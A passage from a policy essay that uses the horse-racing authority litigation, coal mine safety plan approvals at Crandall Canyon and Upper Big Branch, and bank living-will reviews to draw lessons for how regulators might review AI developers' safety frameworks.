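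The FTC's review had some effect. In March 2022 the FTC directed the Authority to modify a proposed enforcement rule that didn't fit the FTC's understanding of the Act, according to *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), which the Justice Department filed in the Supreme Court. But the FTC could insist on changes only if a rule was unlawful, so it had to accept a lawful rule that it thought unwise.

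In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional. The court relied on the private non-delegation doctrine, under which a private body may help exercise federal power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress and executive power to the President, and voters can hold these elected officials to account for how they use that power, but can't vote out the directors of a private corporation.

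The doctrine goes back to the 1930s. A 1935 law let coal producers set wages and control aspects of their competitors' businesses, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1936. Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let producers propose coal prices and a public commission approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld that law in 1940, because the commission decided the prices.

### Congress gives the FTC the last word

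Before the end of 2022, Congress fixed the racing law in much the same way, by giving the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. It took almost all the language from the securities law.

The Authority still writes the first draft of a rule and the FTC reviews it for consistency, but the FTC can now also change a rule because it disagrees with the policy. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all accepted that this power cured the defect in rule-making.

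Duncan points out that the FTC's new power to write rules also strengthens its older power to review the Authority's proposals, because each rule the FTC writes gives it another ground for rejecting later proposals. For example, if the FTC issues a rule allowing a particular horseshoe and the Authority then proposes to ban that horseshoe, the proposal conflicts with a rule the FTC has approved, so the FTC does not have to accept it.

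The horsemen's lawyers replied that the FTC might still have to approve a bad rule and then spend months changing it, while people in the industry had to obey it. Both courts thought the FTC could deal with this by making a general rule that delayed when new rules take effect. The Sixth Circuit also noted that the Act sets no deadline for publishing a proposal, so the FTC could hold one back until it had finished its own version.

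That second solution would let an agency delay a proposal indefinitely. In horse racing, the existing rule would normally remain in force, so the delay might change little. But an AI developer waiting for approval of a framework for a new model could lose months to a competitor, so a law that let a reviewer amend frameworks would also need a deadline for starting the review.

According to the Sixth Circuit, the amendment made it clear who is responsible for the rules. The FTC has the final word on their content, so the public can fairly praise or blame the FTC for them. The court thought this applied even when the FTC leaves a rule alone, because deciding not to change it is also a policy choice.

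### Who enforces the racing rules

Courts disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. It can investigate people, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue for injunctions. By June 2026 its website listed 3,307 rulings. A private company handles day-to-day drug enforcement, including testing horses and bringing charges.

A person who receives a sanction can ask an FTC administrative law judge to consider the case afresh, and can then ask the FTC itself to review it. But the sanction normally takes effect in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. In one case Duncan describes, a veterinarian still had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban began. Investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review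 it.

The Fifth Circuit found that reviewing sanctions afterwards is not enough to put the government in charge. By then, private investigators have already searched a barn or questioned its owner. An owner may also settle to avoid the cost of fighting, and then the FTC may never consider the case. When the Authority sues for an injunction, the Act gives the FTC no role.

The court saw a clear contrast with the SEC. The SEC can investigate brokers and enforce FINRA's rules itself. It can also remove FINRA's directors for cause or take away its role. The FTC can do none of this to the Horseracing Authority. (The court didn't decide whether FINRA's own role is constitutional.)

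The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions, partly because Oklahoma and the other challengers had attacked the law as a whole and so had to show that no application of it would be valid. The court gave a hypothetical example of a valid application, in which a camera catches a jockey using the whip too often. The Authority proposes a penalty without having searched anything, and the FTC watches the same film and makes its own decision before the penalty becomes final.

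The judges also disagree about how far the FTC's power to rewrite rules extends. In its earlier decision, the Sixth Circuit suggested that the FTC could use it to control every aspect of enforcement, for example by banning overly broad subpoenas. Duncan answered that Congress had given enforcement to the Authority, and an agency can't change that division of work by writing a rule. In his view, the power to rewrite rules fixes the problem with the Authority writing them but not the problem with it enforcing them.

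### Back to the Supreme Court

On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the rulings of all three circuits and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. That case concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a telephone subsidy. The company prepared financial projections, which the FCC could revise before they took effect. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC kept the power to decide.

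The circuits remained split after the new decision. The Sixth Circuit upheld the racing law again in December 2025. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reissued its earlier ruling, which accepted the rule-making provisions and struck down the enforcement ones. The Eighth Circuit, which had upheld both in 2024, had not issued a new ruling by July, according to FBT Gibbons.

Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the government and the Authority asked it in August to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In their brief of 28 August, Sauer and colleagues urged the Court to take the Fifth Circuit case and put Oklahoma's on hold. They said the Court did not need to review the rule-making provisions, because the appeals courts no longer disagreed about them.

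The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Act remains in force in most of the circuit, though a separate injunction blocks enforcement in Louisiana. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that Texas, which has not joined the system, can't send broadcasts of its races to betting sites in other states, while Louisiana still can.

As in the fisheries, some of those who must follow the rules have fought them in court. The horsemen's groups that sued represent about 30,000 people. FBT Gibbons reports that much of the frustration is with enforcement that people see as uneven or unfair, rather than with having national rules. Churchill Downs, which stages the Kentucky Derby, won a separate case in April 2026 over a fee formula based on prize money. The Authority has since switched to charging by the number of starts.

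### Whether a broad veto would satisfy the courts

The racing cases don't quite establish that a private body may write rules only if the government can rewrite them. Duncan describes the original defect as the FTC's inability to question the Authority's policy choices. Congress could perhaps have fixed this by letting the FTC reject any rule it thought unwise.

Both readings have support. The courts often say that an agency must be able to approve, disapprove "or" modify a private proposal, which could mean that any real control is enough. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court likewise emphasised that the FCC kept the power to decide and that nothing took effect without its agreement. But the Fifth Circuit's 2022 decision contrasted the SEC, which could change FINRA's rules, with the FTC, which could only recommend changes. The Supreme Court also noted that the FCC could revise the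 private company's figures.

FERC's arrangement with NERC would be a good test of how much control the government must keep. FERC can't write a reliability standard, but it can reject one as not in the public interest, and it can order NERC to address a problem even if NERC would rather not. However, FERC can't put its preferred wording into force if NERC keeps proposing something else. FERC's veto might satisfy a court that cares about who has the final say, but it might not satisfy one that insists on government control of the content.

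Congress could avoid the uncertainty by expressly giving an AI agency the power to modify any standard an industry body writes. That power would matter most if developers adopted shared standards, as OpenAI has suggested, and Congress made them binding. A small developer would then have to follow rules written by its largest competitors, which is close to what the Supreme Court condemned in the coal industry.

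### A developer that writes rules only for itself

A company's own safety framework is different because it doesn't regulate other companies. If OpenAI promises two weeks of specialist testing, the law can penalise OpenAI for breaking that promise, but the promise doesn't require Anthropic to do any. This matters because the Sixth Circuit explains the doctrine partly by saying that the government may not let private individuals regulate one another.

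The doctrine therefore probably doesn't require the government to be able to rewrite each developer's framework. The racing decisions don't settle the question, since the Authority's rules bind thousands of other people. But it would be odd to say that a company exercises government power when it makes a promise about its own conduct, especially if a public official enforces the promise, as in California.

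This argument depends on the developer having written the framework, not just agreed to it. Horse owners and trainers must sign an agreement to follow the Authority's rules before they can take part in covered races. Somebody else wrote those rules and could change them, and owners and trainers who refused to sign would lose their livelihood. The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions despite these signed agreements.

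A framework could also affect outsiders if Congress gave it wider legal effects. Suppose a law protected any developer from lawsuits as long as it followed its own framework. A developer that had promised to respond to dangerous activity within six hours could then defeat an injured person's lawsuit by showing that it had responded in five. By choosing six hours, the company would have limited that person's right to sue. The Authority's racing rules override state law, and a framework that did the same could replace protections that a state legislature had enacted. Either arrangement would greatly strengthen the case for requiring government control over the text.

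Private reviewers raise a different problem from private drafters. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations can recommend corrections, which seems to be the kind of advice *Consumers' Research* allows. If Congress let them impose corrections or fines, it would be safer for the government to decide on these before they took effect, because the Fifth Circuit found later review insufficient.

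These are limits on federal power. A state that wanted private bodies to write or enforce its AI rules would have to check its own constitution, and the Sixth Circuit notes that state constitutions place similar limits on private parties' use of public authority.

The Sixth Circuit reasoned that when a regulator can amend the rules, the public knows whom to blame. Congress might want to grant that power for this reason even where the Constitution doesn't require it. But the power would shift some of the blame away from the developer. If a regulator could have replaced the multiple-choice quiz and didn't, the developer could say after a disaster that the government had chosen to keep it.

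## Coal mine safety plans and the dispute over who is responsible for them

Since 1969, American coal companies have had to write safety plans for their own mines and get the government to approve them. Each plan binds only the company that submits it, so it is closer to an AI safety framework than a fishery council's catch limits or a national rule on horseshoes. (Braithwaite took some of his evidence about companies' commitment to their own rules from these mines.)

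Under the Mine Act of 1977, the operator of an underground coal mine needs a roof control plan to stop the roof from falling in and a ventilation plan to clear away methane and dust. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, reviews both. Judge Pillard (2015) explains in *Prairie State Generating Company LLC v. Secretary of Labor* that no mine may operate without approved plans, which bind the operator as firmly as ordinary regulations. Congress chose this system because mines differ so much in their geology and equipment.

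### What MSHA can demand

The mine operator writes the first draft of the plan and sends it to one of MSHA's district managers. It must also show the draft to the miners' representative, who can send the manager comments. An AI law could give the same right to the engineers who would have to carry out a framework. A manager who thinks the plan is inadequate must explain why, and then negotiates with the operator.

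Federal rules list criteria for roof plans, such as the spacing of roof bolts and the size of the coal pillars that hold up the roof. A district manager can require additional measures, and can also approve a plan that doesn't meet all the criteria if the operator can still control the roof.

Coal companies feared that MSHA managers would use individual plans to impose rules on the whole industry without the public notice and comment that a general rule requires. A federal appeals court tried to reassure them in 1976, as Judge Ripple recounts in *Mach Mining, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2013). It said that a ventilation plan should deal only with ventilation at that particular mine, and that the operator could always refuse MSHA's terms. But in *United Mine Workers of America v. Dole* (1989), Chief Judge Wald held that a plan could also include precautions that most mines need. The manager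 must still consider the operator's alternatives. In 1985 the commission that hears mining disputes overturned one manager's decision because he had applied an MSHA guideline by rote.

An AI regulator would face this problem almost immediately. If it made OpenAI promise two weeks of specialist testing for biological weapons risks, it would want the same from Anthropic and Google. After a few such negotiations, it would have written a general rule in private.

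*Dole* also shows that standards that can't be lowered, like those Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for AI, can be harder to update. The Mine Act forbids the Secretary of Labor to replace a safety standard with one that protects miners less. In 1988 the Secretary issued new general rules to replace some of the criteria for roof plans, and the miners' union sued. The court held the new rules invalid because the Secretary hadn't explained how they protected miners as well as the old criteria did, though it didn't find that the new rules were more dangerous.

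### When the two sides can't agree

In 2008 the Prairie State Generating Company proposed a new mine in southern Illinois, in an area where MSHA knew of dangers from methane and roof falls. The company and the district manager held more than 30 discussions over the following year but still disagreed on these points.

| | Company's proposal | District manager's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of each cut into the coal | 40 feet | 20 feet |
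| Width of tunnels | 20 feet | 18 feet |
| Diagonal width where tunnels cross | 68 feet | 64 feet |
| Air supply per minute | 9,000 to 12,000 cubic feet | 20,000 to 25,000 cubic feet |

The Mine Act has no procedure for resolving a dispute like this, so MSHA and the operators developed their own. The operator tells MSHA that it will start mining without an approved plan, and MSHA issues a "technical citation" with a token fine (Prairie State's two citations cost it $200). The operator ends the violation by promptly adopting terms that satisfy MSHA. It then challenges the citation before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of MSHA, and can appeal the commission's decision to a federal appeals court.

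MSHA formally has a veto, and a mine stays shut until MSHA approves its plan. Because the operator can open the mine by accepting MSHA's terms, the default outcome is close to a plan that the government wrote. MSHA therefore has less reason to accept a weak plan than a reviewer whose only alternative to approval is a ban.

The operator also starts at a disadvantage when it appeals. In *Mach Mining*, MSHA had approved a ventilation system for two sections of an Illinois mine but refused the same system for a third. After eight months of failed negotiation, the company asked the commission to decide for itself whether the company's plan was suitable. Two of the commissioners thought it should, citing earlier decisions in which MSHA had to prove that the operator's plan was unsuitable and that MSHA's own plan was suitable.

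Ripple disagreed. He reasoned that approving a plan means setting a standard, a job Congress gave to the Secretary of Labor, so the commission should ask only whether the refusal was arbitrary. The refusal stands if the manager considered the relevant facts and drew a reasonable conclusion, even if the commission would have preferred the operator's plan. Pillard later accepted the same approach in Prairie State's case.

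MSHA sometimes loses under this test. In *Sec'y of Labor v. Knight Hawk Coal, LLC*, an appeals court ruled that MSHA acted arbitrarily when it revoked a mine's ventilation plan, because the agency hadn't adequately explained what was wrong with the plan.

Prairie State's appeal lasted until June 2015, and the company lost. But once the manager had seen the mine operate safely with 20-foot cuts, he allowed the 40-foot cuts. An AI regulator could similarly require strict safeguards for a developer's first model of a new kind and relax them as evidence comes in. But it couldn't expect the courts to settle a dispute while the model still mattered.

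The courts have described responsibility for these plans in two ways. In the 1976 decision, the court stressed that the operator adopts the plan and the Secretary doesn't formulate it. In *Dole*, the court said that the Secretary "always retain[s] final responsibility" for deciding what a plan must include. Both descriptions are accurate, so after an accident each side can quote the one that supports its position.

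### A weak review at Crandall Canyon

Nine people died at Crandall Canyon, a deep coal mine in Utah, in August 2007. The operator, a subsidiary of Murray Energy, was removing the pillars of coal that earlier miners had left to support the roof. More than 2,000 feet underground, the weight of the rock above can make a pillar burst and throw coal into the tunnels. Miners call this a bump. A major bump on 6 August led to the deaths of six miners, and three rescuers died ten days later.

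The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Could Not Show It Made the Right Decision* (2008) reconstructs how MSHA approved the plan for this work. The operator wanted to mine two thick barriers of coal, known as the North and South barriers.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2006 | MSHA asks the operator to explain inconsistencies in its proposal |
| 2 February 2007 | MSHA approves the removal of pillars in the North barrier |
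| 11 March | A severe bump forces the operator to abandon the North barrier |
| 28 March | An MSHA inspector records that the roof plan is adequate, without having visited the damaged area |
| 15 May | MSHA receives a report from the operator's consultants that describes the bump |
| 16 May | The operator submits its plan for the South barrier |
| 15 June | MSHA approves it |
| 6 August | The South barrier bump |

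The operator had hired an engineering firm to model the pillars on a computer. After the March bump, the firm recommended pillars measuring 80 by 129 feet in the South barrier, compared with 80 by 92 feet in the North. It expected these to give "a reliable level of protection" at depths of up to 2,200 feet.

The result depended heavily on how strong the engineers assumed the coal was, and they used a higher figure than the model's default. After the collapse, the federal research institute that produced the model called their analysis "very unconservative" and concluded that they had overstated the coal's strength.

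MSHA nearly caught this in 2006, when a first-year engineer in the district office ran the same institute's software and found the inconsistencies that prompted the November letter. MSHA staff then met the operator and resolved the differences in favour of the operator's engineers, but nobody recorded why. In a memo written after the collapse, the supervisor responsible for roof plans listed coal strength as one of the issues they had settled.

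An AI developer's test results can depend on similar choices, such as how hard the testers tried to get dangerous help from the model. A reviewer who reads only the conclusions will miss these choices. At Crandall Canyon, the most junior reviewer apparently found the right question by rerunning the analysis, but the office let the operator's consultants answer it.

Before recommending approval of the South barrier plan, the supervisor also required the operator to leave some extra pillars standing. The consultants had advised against leaving pillars there. He didn't discuss the change with them or run the model again, because he thought more pillars could only make the mine more stable. He may have been right, but the consultants later said that they couldn't assess the effect without more information. The plan that the company had nominally written therefore included an official's change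 that nobody had tested.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general concluded that MSHA had been negligent. MSHA headquarters required each district to have 20 controls for reviewing plans, and the district responsible for Crandall Canyon had left 12 of them out of its written procedure. The district had a technical checklist, but staff rarely if ever used it. The district manager relied on the supervisor's judgment, and the supervisor wrote down no criteria. MSHA's specialist engineering centre could have helped, but the district didn't ask. The manager said the centre was too small to join every review and would have reached the same conclusion.

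Information about the March bump also did not reach the people who needed it. An inspector from the Bureau of Land Management, which leased part of the land to the mine, saw coal thrown into the tunnels and found the stresses "very concerning". The bureau had no arrangement for sharing his observations with MSHA. According to the MSHA supervisor, the operator never reported how bad the damage was. Even so, MSHA had the consultants' report a month before the approval, and it described "heavy damage" from a large bump.

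The inspector general also looked for signs that the operator had influenced the review. In June a mine official had emailed the supervisor, saying he was under pressure from his own managers and needed help getting the plan approved. MSHA approved it two days later. The auditors tried to compare this review with those of mines that Murray Energy didn't own, but MSHA had kept too few records of any of them. MSHA cited heavy penalties against another Murray mine as evidence that it hadn't favoured the company, and objected to the word "negligent".

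The audit did not try to find out what caused the collapse, and poor records don't prove that a decision was wrong. MSHA investigated the accident separately and concluded in July 2008 that the mine's design was inadequate. MSHA had approved that design, but it fined the operator and its engineering consultants, who had drawn it up, for their part in the disaster.

### Who wrote the plan at Upper Big Branch

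On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy. MSHA had approved the mine's current base ventilation plan in September 2009 and had since approved revisions to it, according to MSHA's *Ventilation Plans*.

Three weeks after the explosion, Massey director Stanley Suboleski blamed MSHA for those changes, saying it had required them and that they significantly reduced the fresh air reaching the area that exploded. He said Massey's engineers had resisted and had once shut down production for two days, according to the West Virginia Record's *Massey and regulators at odds over ventilation flaws*. The company also said the mine had used its own ventilation design for 14 years. Under the new one, air full of dust and methane had to take a roundabout route to the exhaust fan, International Coal News reported.

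MSHA replied the next day that it had let Massey choose between repairing the problem and revising the plan. A senior MSHA official later wrote a long rebuttal in an internal memo that leaked to the Associated Press (Insurance Journal, 2010).

Both sides could have been honestly describing the same events. Suppose a reviewer rejects an AI developer's section on monitoring three times and approves the fourth version. The developer will feel forced to write that version, while the reviewer will remember leaving the wording to the developer. Dated drafts and written reasons for each rejection would let an outsider judge between the two accounts.

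In June 2010 Massey said it would sue to limit MSHA to checking whether ventilation plans followed prudent engineering practice, according to Claims Journal's *Massey Suing to Limit Government Oversight of Mine Ventilation* (2010). The case covered 14 Massey mines but not Upper Big Branch. Massey's lawyer argued that an operator had to give in to MSHA or let it shut the mine, with jobs and sales contracts at stake, according to the West Virginia Record's *MSHA forces owners to jeopardize miners, Massey argues*. MSHA answered that the company should take its objections to the review commission.

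Massey had a point about MSHA's leverage. An operator that uses the technical citation has to work under MSHA's terms during the appeal, and Prairie State's appeal took years. But a citation also puts the operator's objection on record before anyone gets hurt, which makes it far more believable than an objection first made public after a disaster.

### What the investigators concluded

West Virginia's governor appointed an independent panel under Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA. In May 2011 the panel concluded that Massey could have prevented the explosion. The company hadn't ventilated the mine properly, had let explosive coal dust build up without spreading enough crushed limestone over it, and had failed to maintain the water sprays on its cutting machine. The panel also criticised MSHA for not using all its powers to make Massey obey the law.

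MSHA published its own findings that December, concluding that a small amount of methane had caught fire at the cutting machine and set off a much larger explosion of coal dust. Massey had left out roof supports that its approved plan required, and a roof fall had then restricted the flow of air. MSHA called the company's unlawful practices the root cause.

MSHA had an interest in clearing its own ventilation decisions, but the state panel also placed most of the blame on Massey. The company had suggested that a surge of methane outside its control might have caused the explosion. Massey's general counsel said the company's findings differed from MSHA's, according to Schmidt's *Massey responds to MSHA report on UBB blast*.

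These findings mostly concern compliance and don't establish that the ventilation changes MSHA wanted were good. The trade magazine Coal Age argued that officials had pushed Massey into a system better suited to Pennsylvania, where mines deal with gas differently, but conceded that the change may have had nothing to do with the explosion. A reviewer can therefore push a company into a worse plan without causing the accident that follows, though people will still ask about the accident first.

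### How approval spreads the blame

Massey was still legally responsible, despite its argument about authorship. The Mine Act penalises an operator for breaking its approved plan, whoever suggested the wording. Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011, agreed to a settlement of about $209 million. In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive at the time of the explosion, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. He was still blaming MSHA's ventilation changes when he ran for the US Senate in 2018.

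If a developer follows an approved framework and the framework still fails, the developer would have a much better case. Suppose a regulator objects to a developer's monitoring system and approves a replacement that the developer's engineers had warned against. If the replacement misses an attack, the developer can point to the warning. A regulator that wants to avoid this should specify the result it needs, such as an alert within 30 minutes, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. If the regulator insists on a particular method, it should test that method and publicly accept responsibility for it.

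A careless approval can also make a weak plan look stronger than it is. At Crandall Canyon, MSHA's inspectors repeatedly ticked the "Adequate" box during their regular visits, usually with little explanation. Someone who saw those forms would reasonably have assumed that an expert had assessed the danger. If an AI regulator approved a framework after checking only that it covered every required topic, customers might likewise assume that an expert had assessed the multiple-choice quiz on biological weapons. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing which of the developer's claims it had tested and which it had taken on trust.

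### What the inquiries recommended

The inspector general made nine recommendations after Crandall Canyon, including explicit criteria for judging plans, active supervision by MSHA's managers, and a new review of the roof plans of every underground mine. None would have required MSHA to write the plans. A Senate committee focused instead on individual responsibility and urged the Secretary of Labor to refer the case for prosecution, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Reports Highlight MSHA's Failures at Crandall Canyon Mine*.

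MSHA accepted all nine recommendations. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General later returned to the subject, and its *Roof Control Plan Review & Monitoring* (2013) records that MSHA answered "clearly yes" to the question of whether its changes had improved the review of roof plans. MSHA was assessing its own work, and the improvements in roof safety it cited could also have had other causes.

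After Upper Big Branch, the state panel recommended better monitoring of gas and dust, and stronger penalties that would apply to company executives. MSHA's internal review of March 2012 found that its inspectors had missed serious hazards at the mine, and recommended better training and supervision. Both focused on making operators follow the rules, which fits the evidence that Massey hadn't followed its plans.

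### A proposal to limit what MSHA can require

On 1 July 2025, MSHA proposed to end district managers' power to require additional measures in roof and ventilation plans. MSHA's *Ventilation Plan Approval Criteria* (2025) argues that this power may violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause because it gives district managers significant regulatory authority. The fishermen who challenged the regional councils relied on the same clause.

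WKMS's *Trump's mine agency wants to strip power from its own safety managers* (2025) reports that mining companies say the change would make enforcement more consistent, while critics warn that it would make mines more dangerous. MSHA held public hearings on the two proposals in September 2026. Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor streamlines five mine safety rules* lists the five rules MSHA finalised on 10 November, and neither proposal is among them.

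Operators would still need MSHA's approval, since the Mine Act requires it. A manager who thought a mine needed twice as much air could perhaps still reject the plan as unsuitable, but would have less authority to specify the fix. Operators would have a weaker claim that MSHA had written their plans. They might also have to guess what MSHA would approve, and a manager might approve a plan that met every listed criterion despite knowing about a danger the list left out.

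## Banks' wind-down plans and repeated rejection

A large American bank's wind-down plan, which bankers and regulators call a living will, describes how the bank could fail without damaging the rest of the financial system. Regulators can reject the plan more than once while the bank stays open, whereas an underground coal mine can't operate without an approved plan. The penalties grow only if the bank keeps failing to produce a better plan.

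Congress began requiring living wills after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt without preparing for it, which reportedly made the crisis worse, and the government then provided tens of billions of dollars to keep other firms from going bankrupt too. Under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large financial company must explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. Two agencies review the plan: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

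The plans have much in common with AI safety frameworks. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 79 companies that had to file one. But eight American and seven foreign banks accounted for nearly all the weaknesses regulators had found, according to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*. Each bank plans for its own business and for an event it has never experienced. No American bank of this size has gone through bankruptcy under its plan.

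Officials could have written the banks' wind-down plans themselves. GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016) notes that under international standards from 2011, which American regulators helped develop, public authorities are expected to prepare such plans.

### From a letter to a forced sale

If the agencies jointly find that a plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they can increase the pressure in four steps.

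1. They notify the bank in writing which parts of the plan are deficient.
2. The bank submits a revised plan, normally within 90 days.
3. If the revision doesn't fix the deficiencies, the agencies may make the bank hold more capital or more cash, or restrict its growth, activities or operations.
4. If the bank still has no adequate plan two years after that, they may order it to sell parts of its business. They must first consult a council of financial regulators.

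The restrictions in the third step end on the day both agencies accept a revised plan, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. These steps give the agencies options between accepting a weak plan and closing a bank, which makes their threats easier to believe.

An AI regulator could use a similar sequence with much shorter deadlines. It could first stop a developer from releasing new models, and order the withdrawal of existing ones only if the developer still had no acceptable framework some months later.

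Neither bank regulator can start this process alone. If one considers a weakness a deficiency and the other doesn't, they classify it as a shortcoming, which the bank normally has to fix only in its next plan. If they disagree about whether it is even a shortcoming, they mention it in their letter but make no formal finding. This protects banks from one agency's mistakes, but it also lets the more lenient agency decide the outcome.

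### Nearly four years to a joint rejection

Eleven companies filed the first plans in 2012. The agencies asked for more information in the second round, and in August 2014 they told the companies that those plans were still poor. The Federal Reserve said the plans relied on unrealistic or badly supported assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave. The companies had also failed to make, or sometimes to identify, the changes to their structure that would make an orderly failure more likely.

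The FDIC's board concluded that none of the 11 plans was credible. The Federal Reserve's board did not join that conclusion because it saw the early plans as a foundation for better ones. Without its agreement, the FDIC's conclusion had no legal consequences, but both agencies told the companies to make significant progress by 2015.

On 13 April 2016 the agencies finally agreed on some rejections. Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues (2016), in *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans*, list Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo as the five banks whose plans failed. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so Citigroup was the only one of the eight that neither agency rejected. (The Federal Reserve (2016) also had to reissue Morgan Stanley's letter, which had called one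 shortcoming a deficiency by mistake. The correction didn't change what the bank had to fix.)

The five banks had until 1 October to fix their deficiencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Find Certain Bank Living Wills ‘Not Credible’* (2016). In December the agencies accepted four of the revisions but found that Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three deficiencies. They barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries, and warned that they would cap the size of its non-bank business if it failed again. Wells Fargo submitted another revision in March 2017. The agencies accepted it in April and lifted the restrictions.

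These restrictions were mild for a bank that did most of its business in the United States, yet Wells Fargo fixed its plan within about four months. The threat of stricter limits may have helped, but the bank was also in a scandal over accounts its staff had opened without customers' permission, so it had other reasons to satisfy regulators. The agencies have never ordered a bank to sell part of its business because of a bad living will.

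| Plans | Agencies' response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | August 2014 | FDIC alone finds all 11 not credible |
| 2015 | April 2016 | Agencies jointly reject five of eight |
| Revisions, October 2016 | December 2016 | Four banks pass and Wells Fargo fails again |
| Wells Fargo's revision, March 2017 | April 2017 | Wells Fargo passes |
| 2017 to 2021 | After each round | No deficiencies at the eight American banks, but some shortcomings every time |
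| 2023 | June 2024 | Weaknesses at four banks; FDIC alone calls Citigroup's a deficiency |
| 2025 | May 2026 | No deficiencies or shortcomings at the eight banks |

The weaknesses in the 2023 plans concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A failing bank has to get out of huge numbers of these contracts without causing panic. The Federal Reserve classified Citigroup's weakness as a "shortcoming", so Citigroup had until its next plan to fix it instead of the usual 90 days. By May 2026 Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had all dealt with the problem, according to the FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

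The original requirement to file every year also caused problems. In 2016, GAO found that the agencies took nine months on average to review a plan, which left about three months before the next one was due. A bank could need all of that time just to get internal approval. In 2019, the agencies changed the cycle to two or three years, depending on the company.

### What the banks changed

The largest companies told GAO in 2016 that planning had led to some improvements in how they operated. Companies with smaller non-bank businesses generally said they had gained little. Both groups had an interest in how Congress saw the rule, but the largest would have had no reason to mention benefits if they had only wanted to complain about its cost.

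The planning also changed how the banks were organised. They simplified their networks of subsidiaries and wrote procedures for deciding when to file for bankruptcy. A bank that files too late may no longer have the money to keep its subsidiaries running, so the banks also built models to estimate how much cash and capital their subsidiaries would need during a bankruptcy.

Jonathan Gould thinks regulators went too far. He supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, sits on the FDIC's board, and used to draft living wills. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he objects that the models used in these plans rely heavily on assumptions, yet can limit how a bank uses its money today. He had checked some of these models for banks and thought they were less rigorous than other financial models. His complaint is evidence that the plans affected the banks' operations and not only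 their paperwork.

### Guidance that banks treated as binding

On the day they rejected the five plans, the agencies published guidance for the next ones. It told the banks to "satisfactorily address" its contents. Gould reports that the banks generally followed it, because they wanted to pass and because the agencies could eventually break up a bank that kept failing. The agencies asked for public comments on largely the same guidance in 2018, after the banks had followed it, and finalised it in 2019.

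Guidance doesn't have the force of law, as GAO notes of a later version for another group of banks. But the officials who wrote the guidance also decide whether a bank's plan is credible, so a sensible bank will probably follow it. Although the banks still wrote their own plans, officials had chosen many of the topics and calculations.

The banks needed some guidance. The Dodd-Frank Act gives no direction on how to judge whether a plan is credible, and the day before the 2016 rejections GAO criticised the agencies for keeping their criteria secret. Gould says the five banks failed to meet expectations that nobody had stated publicly. The agencies told banks what they wanted by publishing guidance, but they did not ask for comments first, which they would have had to do for a binding rule.

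The agencies added further requirements through feedback letters. In 2024 they told the eight banks to develop an "assurance framework", a system for checking that they could do what their plans said, with at least five elements. Gould complains that the process began with planning, then added capabilities, and then added assurance that the capabilities work. He called this an "extralegal process" when he abstained from the FDIC's vote on the 2026 letters.

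Each addition is easy to defend. For example, a plan to sell a subsidiary over a weekend is useless if the bank can't value the subsidiary in time, so somebody should check whether it can. Gould's stronger argument is that the requirements appeared in letters to a few banks, without the public having a chance to comment first.

An AI regulator with only a veto could therefore end up drafting frameworks through its guidance, as well as its reasons for rejecting them. To prevent this, Congress would have to restrict the guidance too, but then developers would have to guess what would pass. A better solution might be to let the regulator write general requirements openly, after public comment, and use letters to developers only to explain how their frameworks fall short of those requirements.

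### Whether the plans got better, longer or more alike

The agencies found 20 deficiencies and 151 shortcomings in the big American and foreign banks' plans from 2013 to 2023. Plans filed by 2015 accounted for 86% of all the weaknesses. Officials told GAO that the plans had matured as the agencies and the banks learned more about the problem.

The decline doesn't prove that the plans would work, because the agencies judged them against agency guidance and might also have become more lenient. The resubmissions are better evidence of improvement, since the banks had to fix specific faults. But in the 2023 plans, more than ten years after the first ones, four of the most experienced banks in the system still had weaknesses in how they would unwind their derivatives.

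According to Gould, teams at the banks and the agencies spend months or even years on plans with "lengthy narratives and interminable appendices". He thinks the plans are of little use to a manager or regulator dealing with a failing bank. He wants to cut these requirements and gives no page counts to show how much the plans have grown. But a document that takes months to review will be hard to use over a weekend, which may be all the time a failing bank has.

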